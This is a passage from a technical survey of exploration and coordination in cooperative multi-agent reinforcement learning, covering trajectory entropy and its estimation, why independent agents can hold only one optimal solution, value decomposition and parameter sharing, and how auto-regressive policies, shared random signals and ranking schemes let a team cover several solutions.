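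Maximising trajectory entropy can also lead to different behaviour from maximising visitation entropy. In a deterministic environment, choosing every action with equal probability maximises trajectory entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues compared the two objectives in a chain of 31 states with two actions, episodes of 20 steps, and a 10% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy acted almost at random, while the policy with the highest visitation entropy spread its visits more evenly along the chain. Without a reward, high trajectory entropy therefore doesn't indicate that a policy explores well.

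Trajectory entropy is easier to optimise than the entropy of the state distribution, because each step adds an amount that depends only on the current state and the policy there. A planning program can treat that amount like a reward. The entropy of the state distribution can't be split into such amounts. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to keep it low at every step, and proved that even approximating the lowest achievable level is NP-hard. In games that never end, trajectory entropy is often infinite, so researchers use the average amount added per step instead.

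With several agents, the entropy also depends on whose visits are counted. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) distinguishes the entropy of the team's joint state, the entropy of each agent's own state, and the entropy of the average of the agents' state distributions. For N agents, the entropy of the average can exceed the entropy of the joint state by up to log N. For example, if agent 1 always goes to X and agent 2 always goes to Y, the average distribution has an entropy of log 2, although the joint state is always the same.

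### Estimating the entropy

Researchers who have the policy can estimate the agents' part of the entropy without knowing how the environment works. They run the team for M episodes, add up −log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the steps of each episode, and average the totals, where hₜ is everything the agents have observed up to step t. This estimate is unbiased for any M. For the XOR team that plays its solutions 90% and 10% of the time, each episode gives either 0.11 or 2.30. With 100 episodes, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 around the true value of 0.33.

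When only recordings of play are available, for example from human teams, we can estimate the entropy by putting the observed frequency of each trajectory into the formula. With M episodes, this estimate cannot exceed log M. Ten episodes of the uniform policy in the four-agent permutation game therefore give at most 2.30, well below the true entropy of 3.18. In a long game, every episode may be different, and the estimate is then log M whatever the policy is.

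For trajectories made of continuous quantities such as positions, researchers can use distances instead. The nearest-neighbour estimator of Kozachenko and Leonenko treats each episode as a point in a space of d dimensions, for instance by listing every agent's position at every step. Points lie close together where the probability density is high. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Let ρᵢ be the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius has volume c · ρᵢᵈ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and it contains about k of the n points. The density near point i is therefore about k / (n · c · ρᵢᵈ). Averaging the negative logarithm over all points gives

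Ĥ ≈ log(n/k) + log c + (d/n) Σᵢ log ρᵢ

The standard estimator corrects the error for small k by replacing log(n/k) with ψ(n) − ψ(k). Here ψ is the digamma function, which is similar to the logarithm.

This method's weakness is that its bias shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. With n episodes and d dimensions, the bias shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about four times as many episodes in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. Two robots moving on a flat surface for 50 steps produce trajectories with 200 dimensions. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) shows that in four or more dimensions the bias generally keeps the simple estimator from reaching the best possible accuracy, and gives a weighted version that reduces the bias. According to *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent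 Exploration* (2026), distance-based estimates of a team's joint observations also get worse as the number of agents grows.

The estimator also has trouble with very consistent teams, because if a team repeats one trajectory exactly, some distances are 0 and their logarithms are minus infinity. Adding a little noise to the data or a small constant to the distances avoids this, but the result then depends on that choice. *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (2021) proves that the estimate converges to the true value for bounded data, and constructs an unbounded case in which it does not.

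Many studies measure something simpler than the entropy of whole trajectories. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026) compared a team of simulated rovers' joint positions at different moments of the same episode. The team received a bonus based on the average log distance from each joint position to its fifth-nearest neighbour. This rewards moving around widely, so a team that follows the same long path every time can score well. The positions would have to come from different episodes to measure coverage of several solutions.

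### Continuous actions

If an agent chooses a real number, such as a steering angle, each exact action has probability 0. The policy then has a probability density, and an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The result, called differential entropy, behaves differently from the entropy of a distribution over a finite set of choices.

The entropy of a continuous action can be negative. An action spread evenly over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is about −2.30 for w = 0.1. As the interval shrinks, the action becomes more predictable and its entropy falls towards minus infinity, rather than towards 0 as it would with discrete actions. Zhan and colleagues report that a common default target for the action entropy is minus the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six motors, the target is −6, which is the entropy when each motor's action is spread evenly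 and independently over an interval of width about 0.37.

It also depends on the units. Measuring a movement in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the entropy of each dimension, without any change in behaviour. Policies can still be compared if they all use the same units, because the added amount is the same for each and cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another.

The exponential of a differential entropy is an effective width or volume, rather than a number of trajectories. Suppose one team's action is distributed uniformly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, while another team's is distributed uniformly from 0 to 2. Both have an entropy of log 2 because the entropy depends only on the total width, so it can't distinguish the first team's two separate modes from the second team's single broad one.

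The exponential rule for maximising return plus entropy also applies to continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) gives the best action density in state s as exp(Q(s, a)/λ) divided by its integral over all actions, where Q is the action's long-run value and λ replaces α. The integral must be finite, which it is if the actions and their values are both bounded. Two peaks in Q of equal height and width then receive equal probability. If one peak is twice as wide, it receives twice as much, even though its best action is no better.

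## Why can agents that choose independently hold only one solution?

The uniform policy in the four-agent permutation game plays all 24 solutions and never fails. A central controller can follow this policy, but four agents who pick their numbers independently cannot. If such a team always succeeds, it plays the same solution every time. A short counting argument shows why and gives the exact limit for any one-step game.

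### The box argument

Take a one-step game in which all agents have the same information. Let Sᵢ be the set of actions that agent i plays with positive probability. Under a product policy, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities:

π(a¹, …, aⁿ) = π¹(a¹) · … · πⁿ(aⁿ)

If the agents choose independently and each agent i plays every action in a set Sᵢ with positive probability, the team plays each combination of those actions with positive probability. The set of combinations, S₁ × … × Sₙ, is a box. In a two-agent payoff table, a box consists of the cells where some chosen rows cross some chosen columns, which need not be adjacent.

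The expected return is a weighted average of the rewards in the box, so a single cell with less than the best reward pulls it below the optimum. An optimal product policy therefore needs a box in which every cell is optimal. The entropies of independent choices add up, and an agent that chooses among |Sᵢ| actions has an entropy of at most log |Sᵢ|. This gives

H(π) = Σᵢ H(πⁱ) ≤ Σᵢ log |Sᵢ| = log( |S₁| · … · |Sₙ| )

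with equality when each agent picks evenly from its set. The greatest entropy of an optimal product policy is therefore log B, where B is the number of cells in the largest all-optimal box.

In the XOR game, the solutions (1, 2) and (2, 1) lie in different rows and different columns. Any box that contains both also contains (1, 1) and (2, 2), which earn 0. The largest all-optimal box therefore has one cell, so the entropy is log 1 = 0. A controller that chooses between the two solutions at random is also optimal, but its policy does not factorise into separate policies for the agents. Garrido-Merchán points out that, in general, an optimal joint policy need not factorise in this way.

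Accepting a slightly lower return doesn't help much. Let x be the probability that an XOR team plays (1, 2) and y the probability that it plays (2, 1). If agent 1 plays action 1 with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, then x = p(1 − q) and y = (1 − p)q, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

√x + √y ≤ 1

A team that plays (2, 1) in 10% of episodes can play (1, 2) in at most 47%, so it fails in at least 43%. Even a team that plays the second solution in only 1% of episodes fails in at least 18%.

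In longer games, independent agents can hold more than one solution because they can react to what they have seen. Suppose that before an XOR game, agent 1 stands on the left or the right, where agent 2 can see it, and neither position reduces the reward. Agent 1 can toss a coin to pick a side, and the team can play (1, 2) after "left" and (2, 1) after "right". Each agent still acts independently given its own history, but the team covers both solutions.

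### How large the box can be

In the permutation game, two agents whose sets share a number will sometimes both pick it and fail. If a team always succeeds, then, its agents' sets cannot overlap. With n agents and n numbers, each set contains exactly one number, so the box has one cell and the entropy is 0, compared with log n! for the uniform policy.

Fu and colleagues state this result as a theorem, but their proof only gives one deterministic policy and notes that its entropy is 0. Unlike the box argument, it doesn't rule out an optimal policy that randomises. The policy they give also has the first n − 1 agents play the same action, which succeeds only if n = 2. Their experiment is still consistent with the theorem. When they trained four agents with separate policies on the permutation game, the entropy fell to 0 with all three seeds.

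The limit is looser when there are more actions than agents. If two agents must choose different actions out of m, the sets they choose from still cannot overlap, but one agent can take half of the actions and the other the rest. With four actions, agent 1 can pick from 1 and 2 while agent 2 picks from 3 and 4.

| Actions | Optimal joint actions | Largest all-optimal box | Greatest entropy, independent agents | Greatest entropy, central controller |
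|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| **3** | 6 | 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| **4** | 12 | 4 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 12 ≈ 2.48 |
| **10** | 90 | 25 | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 90 ≈ 4.50 |

The gap between the last two columns is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 for any number of actions. Optimal independent agents therefore must have zero entropy in tight games such as XOR, but can act randomly in looser ones.

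Extra actions don't help if the agents have to match. In the ten-lever game described earlier, nine matching pairs earn the full payoff of 1, but they all lie on the diagonal of the payoff table. Agents that choose independently and play more than one of these pairs will sometimes mismatch, so their optimal policies can use only one pair and have an entropy of 0. A controller that chooses for both agents can randomize over all nine pairs, which gives an entropy of log 9 ≈ 2.20.

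Even a large box is a single convention that leaves the agents some freedom. In the four-action game, a second team might give actions 3 and 4 to agent 1 and actions 1 and 2 to agent 2. Both teams always succeed, and each has an entropy of log 4. But if the teams swap partners, the two agents in each new pair choose from the same two actions and clash half the time.

### Value decomposition

The box also explains a limit on value-based methods, a popular family of learning methods. These methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the team takes joint action a in state s and plays well afterwards. The team then takes the joint action with the highest value, which requires comparing all the joint actions.

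Value decomposition avoids this search. Each agent i has a local value Qᵢ for each of its own actions, and a mixing function f combines them:

Q(s, a) = f( Q₁(a¹), …, Qₙ(aⁿ); s )

Training adjusts the local values and the mixing function together, using information about the whole team. During play, each agent uses only its own observations to compute its local values, and takes the action with the highest one. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 values in total, instead of one for each of nearly ten million joint actions.

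This works if the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action, a condition known as Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it for cases where several actions tie for best:

best joint actions = (best actions of agent 1) × … × (best actions of agent n)

The right-hand side is a box, so a Q-function can satisfy the condition only if its best joint actions form a box. Those of the XOR game do not. Fu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by cases. If agent 1's local value is higher for action 1 than for action 2, then (2, 1) cannot be among the best joint actions. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. If both agents' local values tie, all four joint actions receive the same value. Value decomposition therefore cannot represent the XOR payoffs.

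The theorem covers every method that satisfies IGM, but some methods have further limits. Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN) add up the local values. QMIX allows any mixing function that never falls when a local value rises. QPLEX can represent essentially every Q-function that satisfies IGM. Garrido-Merchán gives a table that separates them:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
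| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 8 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | −12 | 0 |

This game has only one best cell, so IGM can hold. But agent 2's better action depends on what agent 1 does, and neither VDN nor QMIX can represent such a reversal. The XOR game has the same reversal, and because its best cells don't form a box, QPLEX can't represent that game either.

### Choosing an optimum with the wrong values

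A method can get most of the payoff table wrong and still play perfectly. Suppose agent 1's local values are ½ for action 1 and 0 for action 2, while agent 2's are 0 for action 1 and ½ for action 2. Adding them, as VDN does, gives this table for the XOR game:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | ½ (true reward 0) | 1 (true reward 1) |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0 (true reward 1) | ½ (true reward 0) |

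Three of the four values are wrong, but when each agent takes its best local action, the result is (1, 2) and the team earns 1. The theorem rules out only local values under which both solutions are best.

Whether training finds such values depends on the data. Fu and colleagues first fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to all four payoffs with equal weight, and none reached zero error. With equal weights, the best additive fit assigns ½ to every joint action, so the agents have no reason to prefer any of them. They then let the agents collect their own data, mostly by taking the action that currently looked best and occasionally by acting at random. All three methods learned a value of about 1 for one of the two solutions, though the other values could be far off. In the grid game Bridge, however, QMIX and QPLEX fell short of the optimum.

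*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) includes a version of XOR with continuous actions, in which the best joint actions are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Local values that peak at −1 for one agent and at +1 for the other select one of these optima, so the paper's claim that no local values can recover the optimal strategy is too strong. Local values cannot recover both optima, whereas the paper's joint policy reproduced both from recorded play.

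Another option is to remove QMIX's restriction on the mixing function, as *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does. An unrestricted mixing function can fit any payoff table, including XOR, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents' best local actions form a good joint action. Agents choosing by their local values still reached the optimum in two games with three actions per agent and a best reward of 12, whereas agents using standard QMIX chose joint actions worth 0 and 10.

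Their theory is less convincing than these results. They claim that training is unstable at any exact fit whose local values select a poor joint action, because such a fit is a saddle point of the loss. However, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative, and it equals 0 at every exact fit. Every exact fit is therefore a minimum, not a saddle point of the kind they describe. They also assume a single best joint action, which excludes XOR.

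### Sharing one policy

Parameter sharing means using one network for all agents. It reduces the number of parameters, and the network learns from every agent's experience. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that parameter sharing makes learning more efficient when all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions.

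If two agents with the same network also receive the same input, they have the same action probabilities. In the XOR game they then earn at most ½ on average, like the two identical copies described earlier. The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number n of agents with two actions, 0 and 1. The team earns 1 only if the first half all play 0 and the second half all play 1, or the reverse. If every agent plays 0 with probability p, the expected reward is

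2 · pⁿᐟ² · (1 − p)ⁿᐟ² ≤ 2/2ⁿ

For ten agents this is about 0.002, although agents with separate policies can earn 1.

When agents share a policy, they all use the same set of actions, so the box contains joint actions in which everyone does the same thing. A shared policy can be optimal only if those joint actions are optimal too. In the ten-lever game, for example, two agents can share an optimal policy that always pulls the first lever. In XOR, a shared policy can't be optimal because the agents need to act differently, and this would be true even if the game had only one solution. If only (1, 2) earned 1, a shared policy that plays action 1 with probability p would earn p(1 − p) on average, which is at most ¼.

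Two common remedies are to give each agent its own network or to give the shared network an extra input that identifies the agent, which works like the roles described earlier. Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradient with separate policies can learn an optimal XOR policy. Both remedies still produce product policies, so the team can't cover both solutions unless agents have more information, such as the actions their teammates have already chosen.

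### Results in StarCraft and football

Fu and colleagues also compared these designs on two benchmarks that were standard in 2022. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the video game's built-in opponent. The table gives median percentage win rates over six seeds. RODE is based on value decomposition, and the other three methods use policy gradients.

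| Map | Shared network with identity | Shared network without identity | Separate networks | RODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5m_vs_6m** | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| **6h_vs_8z** | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 | 78.1 |
| **MMM2** | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| **corridor** | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 | 65.6 |

On 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six, adding identity raised the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%. This suggests that the marines benefit from acting differently in similar situations. But the examples above show that identity can be essential in a game with one solution and useless in a game with nine, so the higher win rate doesn't show that the map has several best solutions.

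The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Agents with separate networks can also act differently, yet they won only 44.4%. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of separate networks on maps with many agents to model size, but each network also learns from only one agent's experience. The policy and the critic both received the agent's identity, so the comparison doesn't show which of them needed it.

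The comparison with RODE favours policy gradient more than it should. The win rates with identity and for RODE match figures that Yu and colleagues published a year earlier, where the policy-gradient runs were longer than RODE's. Yu and colleagues also reported that, after the same amount of training as RODE, their method won 65.6% on 5m_vs_6m, against RODE's 71.1%. Across the ten maps that Fu and colleagues selected, its median was higher than RODE's on two, equal on two and lower on six.

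In Google Research Football, the agents control a few attackers against scripted opponents. Fu and colleagues compared policy gradient with two versions of CDS, which adds an exploration reward to QMIX or QPLEX. Here are the median win rates on three of the six scenarios:

| Scenario | Shared network with identity | Separate networks | Better version of CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterattack, easy** | 79.5 | 92.4 | 43.0 |
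| **Corner** | 27.3 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| **Pass and shoot** | 43.4 | 53.3 | 86.8 |

The better of the two policy-gradient designs beat CDS in every scenario except pass and shoot. The experiments did not include a shared network without identity, so they don't test whether identity matters in football. The agents also received individual rewards for scoring and for moving the ball forward, so the task was not strictly cooperative. When Yu and colleagues gave all agents the same reward, their policy-gradient method succeeded in 94.9% of pass-and-shoot episodes, so the low scores with individual rewards are probably weak evidence against policy gradient itself.

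The StarCraft benchmark soon became too easy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their identity and the time step, so they could not react to the battle. These agents still did well on many maps, although they failed on 5m_vs_6m and three others. The paper therefore introduced a new version with random teams and starting positions. The ranking of methods has also changed. In 2025, Hu, Cui and colleagues combined their unrestricted version of QMIX with a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The combination outperformed standard QMIX and QPLEX on three of the original StarCraft maps and three football tasks.

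## How can one team policy cover several solutions and still coordinate?

An XOR team can cover both solutions only if one agent's choice depends on the other's. If nothing that both agents can see varies between episodes, their choices are independent, and the box argument limits them to one solution. They therefore both need to see something that varies, which can be a teammate's action in the same step, a random signal, or what happened earlier in the episode. These options differ in what the team needs during play and in how well its members work with a new partner.

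### Choosing in order

In an auto-regressive policy, the agents choose one after another, and each sees the actions already chosen. In the XOR game, agent 1 tosses a coin and agent 2 takes the other action, so the team always succeeds and plays both solutions equally often. If we number n agents in the order in which they choose, the policy of Fu and colleagues is

π(a | o) = Πᵢ πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ, a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹)

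where oⁱ is agent i's observation. Every distribution over joint actions is a product of this form. If all agents see the state, an auto-regressive team can therefore play anything that a central controller could. Each agent still outputs only one probability for each of its own actions. In the four-agent permutation game, that means four numbers at a time instead of 256.

As calculated earlier, agents that choose in order can solve the permutation game with an entropy of log n! if each picks uniformly at random from the numbers still free. Fu and colleagues trained auto-regressive policies on the four-agent version with three seeds, and the policies consistently learned to use several solutions. In 1,000 episodes, one of the trained teams used all 24 solutions, while a team with separate policies used only one.

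The auto-regressive form makes coverage possible but doesn't ensure it. An auto-regressive team that always plays (1, 2) gets the same reward as one that uses both solutions, so the reward alone doesn't encourage learning both. Fu and colleagues also gave auto-regressive policies a larger bonus for random action choice, with a coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.01, so their comparison changes both the policy form and the bonus. The difference in bonus matters little in the permutation game, because no bonus could let independent agents vary their choices and still always succeed.

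During play, the agents need a fast channel to share their actions, because the last of n agents has to wait for n − 1 choices in every step. They also need to agree on an order in which to act. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) point out in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* that identical agents without names cannot just assume an order, because deciding who goes first is itself an XOR problem.

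If the order is fixed, though, an agent 2 that takes whichever action agent 1 left free will succeed with an agent 1 from any team.

### The Bridge game

Fu and colleagues built Bridge to test the same idea over many steps. Two agents start at opposite corners of a small grid, and each has to reach the other's starting point by crossing a narrow bridge. At each step an agent stays put or moves up, down, left or right, and it receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. A cell holds only one agent, and two agents can't swap places in a single step, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. If both enter the bridge, they block each other and the penalties add up. The map is symmetric, so the reward is the same whichever agent goes first.

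The table shows the average reward over three seeds for methods in which the agents choose independently.

| Method | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **QMIX** | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| **QPLEX** | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| **Policy gradient, shared network without identity** | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| **Policy gradient, shared network with identity** | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| **Policy gradient, separate networks** | −0.48 | 0.00 |
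| **Best possible** | −0.48 | |

Separate networks reach the best reward, but always with the same agent crossing first in the example that Fu and colleagues show. To get both modes, they trained an auto-regressive policy with three additions:

- An attention network combines the agent's observation with the actions already chosen.
- "Multi-step optimisation" applies the policy gradient to the first agent's choice, then to the first two agents' choices together, and so on. In the resulting sum, the i-th of n agents counts n − i + 1 times, so in Bridge the first agent to choose has twice the weight of the second.
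- The training program draws a new order at every step, so that the network doesn't come to rely on one order.

They then measured the policy's entropy in the state where the agents stand at opposite ends of the bridge.

| Policy | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Auto-regressive, all three additions** | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| **Without multi-step optimisation** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
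| **Without random order** | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| **Without attention** | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Choosing between two joint actions with equal probability gives an entropy of 0.69, so 0.74 is consistent with a team that uses both modes and sometimes does something else. Fu and colleagues call all three additions critical, but entropy falls to near zero only when multi-step optimisation is removed. Removing random order or attention leaves the average fairly high but makes the results vary much more between runs.

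The paper doesn't report the auto-regressive team's reward in Bridge. In its example, agent 1 sometimes enters the bridge and sometimes steps aside, and agent 2 responds correctly each time. This is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show how often the team crosses without losing time.

Fu and colleagues concede that auto-regressive learning with these additions converges more slowly than learning with separate policies, particularly with many agents. In StarCraft and football, their auto-regressive teams won between 93% and 100% of games in three scenarios and found new tactics. For example, two marines took turns attacking, so the enemy kept turning from one to the other and never reached either. But they found it hard to identify several distinct solutions in these games by watching, so their evidence that one policy can cover several solutions comes from the permutation game and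 Bridge.

Seeing teammates' actions did not clearly improve the win rate either. A separate football experiment tested this by adding earlier agents' actions to the input of an existing method, without the three additions. The median win rate rose from 54.1% to 60.5% in the easy counterattack and fell from 29.2% to 16.7% in the hard one. The standard deviations were between 35 and 44 percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

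### A shared random signal

The agents don't need to see each other's actions if they all see the same random draw. They could, for instance, start identical random-number generators before the episode. If h is the shared signal, the joint policy is

π(a | o) = E over h of [ Πᵢ πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ, h) ]

For any given h, the agents choose independently. Their choices become correlated because h varies and all of them respond to it.

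Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* that one shared bit, h, reproduces both XOR solutions exactly. They label the actions −1 and +1, and let h be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Shared signal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h = 0** | −1 | +1 | ½ |
| **h = 1** | +1 | −1 | ½ |

The two failures, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), never occur. The agents exchange no messages, and each computes its action from its own input and h.

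The same construction works for K solutions if h has K possible values, which ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits can encode. The 24 solutions of the four-agent permutation game need five bits. But five fair coin tosses have 32 outcomes, which don't divide evenly among 24 solutions, so the team has to draw h uniformly from 24 values to make the solutions equally likely.

A shorter signal is enough if the agents can make some choices independently. Suppose two agents must choose different actions out of four, which gives 12 solutions. The signal can specify agent 1's action, and agent 2 can then pick any of the other three at random. This makes all 12 solutions equally likely with a signal of only four values, or two bits. In a one-step game, the entropy of an optimal policy with a K-valued signal is at most log K + log B, where B is again the number of cells in the largest all-optimal box. The signal adds at most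 log K, and for each of its values the agents choose independently within a box, which adds at most log B.

The proof by Lee and colleagues also lets the probabilities of the solutions depend on all the agents' observations. A generator started before the episode is then not enough, because whoever draws the signal has to know those observations.

A shared signal also creates a new convention about what each of its values means. Suppose team A plays (1, 2) on heads and (2, 1) on tails, while team B does the reverse. Both teams always succeed, and they produce the same distribution over joint actions, with an entropy of log 2. But if agent 1 of team A plays with agent 2 of team B and they see the same coin, they both play 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so the cross-play return is 0. A team can therefore cover every solution and still always fail with an unfamiliar partner, and trajectory entropy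 does not reveal this unless the trajectories include the coin.

### One signal for a whole episode

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses a shared signal to help teams explore. At the start of each episode, a small network draws the signal, z, based on the starting state, and all agents keep it until the episode ends. The agents learn by value decomposition, as in QMIX, but their local values also depend on z. Each agent then takes the action with the highest local value. In the XOR game, such a team could play (1, 2) for one value of z and (2, 1) for another, which QMIX without z can't do.

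Keeping z fixed suits games such as Bridge, where agents that drew a new signal at each step might change roles halfway across. But z depends on the starting state, which a single agent may see only in part, so a component with access to the whole state has to draw z and send it to every agent. Mahajan and colleagues draw z this way during both training and testing.

The agents could learn to ignore z and behave the same way for every value. To prevent this, the method rewards the mutual information between z and the trajectory τ:

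I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ | z)

The first term is the trajectory entropy, and the second is the entropy that remains once z is known. A team that acts at random has a high H(τ), but H(τ | z) is just as high, so the difference is zero. The difference is positive only if different values of z lead to different behaviour. Mahajan and colleagues apply the formula to a version of the trajectory that replaces the actions with action probabilities computed from the local values. They can't calculate the difference directly, so they train a second network to predict z from the trajectory, much like the discriminator that Kumar and colleagues used for single robots.

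This doesn't guarantee that the finished team covers several solutions, because the network that draws z learns only from the return and may end up drawing one value almost every time. The experiments don't show whether the team covers several solutions, because they test only whether it finds a good one. In a ten-step game with a single best plan worth 13, QMIX got stuck at 10, while the new method reached 13 (both figures are medians over 20 random initialisations). To find that plan, the team had to commit to a long sequence of joint actions, and a fixed z helped it do so.

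### Randomness among identical agents

A shared coin does not help agents that are exact copies of each other, with the same observation and no assigned roles. They have the same action probabilities whichever side comes up, so they still succeed in the XOR game at most half the time. Such agents need a random draw that differs between them.

In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws its own random number and broadcasts it to the others. In the XOR game, the agent with the higher number can then take action 1 and the other action 2. All agents send their numbers at the same time, so a team of any size needs only one round of messages. In an auto-regressive team, each agent has to wait for the agents before it to choose.

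Identical agents that always succeed this way also cover every solution. With two agents, each is equally likely to have the higher number, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) each occur half the time. In the n-agent permutation game, all n! rankings are equally likely, so the entropy is log n!, the highest an auto-regressive team can reach. The agents don't depend on a private code for heads and tails, although two separately trained teams could still disagree about which action belongs to the higher number.

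If each agent broadcasts k random bits, the probability that n agents all have different numbers is

(1 − 1/2ᵏ) · (1 − 2/2ᵏ) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ)

For four agents with eight bits each, the formula gives about 97.7%. Patil and colleagues state that no identical agents can solve the permutation game with a higher probability than this. That limit is too strict, because agents with the same number can still randomize again and may choose different actions by chance. Two agents with one bit each have different bits half the time and succeed by chance in half of the remaining cases, so their success probability is ¾, while the formula gives ½. The formula gives only the probability that the ranking alone determines every agent's role.

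In the experiments, all agents share one network, and each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers when it processes the team's information. The table shows the success rates when agents sample their actions.

| Method | Two agents, two actions | Three agents, three actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking by random numbers** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Multi-Agent Transformer (auto-regressive)** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
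| **The same network without the ranking** | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| **QMIX and five other methods** | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The last two rows match fully random play. Replacing the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also gave 0.5 and 0.22, so adding noise was not enough. The "sometimes" in the title is important because agents with separate networks or an identity input can solve XOR without any randomness, though they then play only one solution.

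The ranking also didn't make larger games easy to learn. With five agents and five actions, training failed to converge even with extra rewards to guide it. Random play succeeds in only about 4% of attempts in that game, so the agents rarely encounter a success to learn from. A network trained with two agents and three actions never succeeded when a third agent joined.

### Settling on a solution over time

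Agents can also coordinate without messages or a shared signal if the game lasts long enough. Suppose two agents play the XOR game for T rounds, earn 1 for each success, and see each other's action after every round. Each agent picks its action by tossing its own coin until their actions differ, and then both repeat the action that worked.

Round t fails only if the agents' coins matched in all of the first t rounds, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. The expected number of failed rounds is therefore

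½ + ¼ + … + 2⁻ᵀ = 1 − 2⁻ᵀ

However long the game, the team loses less than one round on average. The agents toss coins in round t only if every earlier round failed, and two coins add two bits of entropy. The trajectory entropy is

2 · (1 + ½ + … + 2⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾) = 4 · (1 − 2⁻ᵀ) bits

| Rounds | Expected rounds lost | Average reward per round | Trajectory entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
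| **2** | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3.00 |
| **5** | 0.97 | 0.81 | 3.88 |
| **10** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.00 |

The entropy approaches 4 bits, which corresponds to 16 equally likely trajectories, although the team only ever settles on one of two conventions. The choice of convention accounts for one bit, and the other three come from how the agents reached agreement. Two of these come from the number of rounds they needed. The third comes from whether they both played 1 or both played 2 in the failed rounds, which adds one bit per failure, with one failure on average.

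Agents with assigned roles can do this while losing fewer rounds. Agent 1 tosses a coin once and repeats the resulting action in every round. Agent 2 plays action 1 in the first round and then always plays the opposite of what agent 1 did. The team loses half a round on average, still settles on each convention half the time, and has an entropy of exactly one bit. However, pairing agents from different teams can put both in the same role. Two agents that both act as agent 1 fail in every round if their coins match, and two that both act as agent 2 always fail. Agents that both toss coins until their actions differ need no roles, so any two of them coordinate as well as if they had trained together.

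In an earlier example, agent 1 could signal its choice by where it stood, without losing any of the round. Here signaling uses up part of a round. This hardly matters in a long game, but it rules the method out when a single failure is serious.

The results from Bridge may include a case of this kind. The game presents each agent's observation as if from its own side of the bridge, so two agents that share a network that isn't told which agent is which begin with the same input and action probabilities. They can only break the tie by chance, after which their positions differ and they can react to each other. That would explain why they scored −0.64, somewhat below the optimum of −0.48 but well above QMIX. Fu and colleagues don't describe how these agents crossed.

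### Diffusion and flow policies

Since 2025, several methods have given agents diffusion or flow policies, which can represent action distributions with more than one peak. A flow policy starts from random noise z and moves it step by step until it becomes an action. To train the policy on a recorded action a, the program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and the point (1 − t)z + ta on the straight line from z to a. It then adjusts a network so that the network's output at that point is closer to a − z, the direction from z to a. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can have one peak at −1 and another at +1, with little in between, while a Gaussian policy can have only one peak.

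Even if each agent's policy has two peaks, the agents may not choose matching ones. Suppose both agents in the XOR game have equal peaks at −1 and +1 and draw their noise independently. All four combinations are equally likely, so the team fails half the time. If the agents instead use a shared coin flip to choose a matching pair, each agent has the same two peaks but the team never fails. Plots of each agent's actions alone would look the same for both teams.

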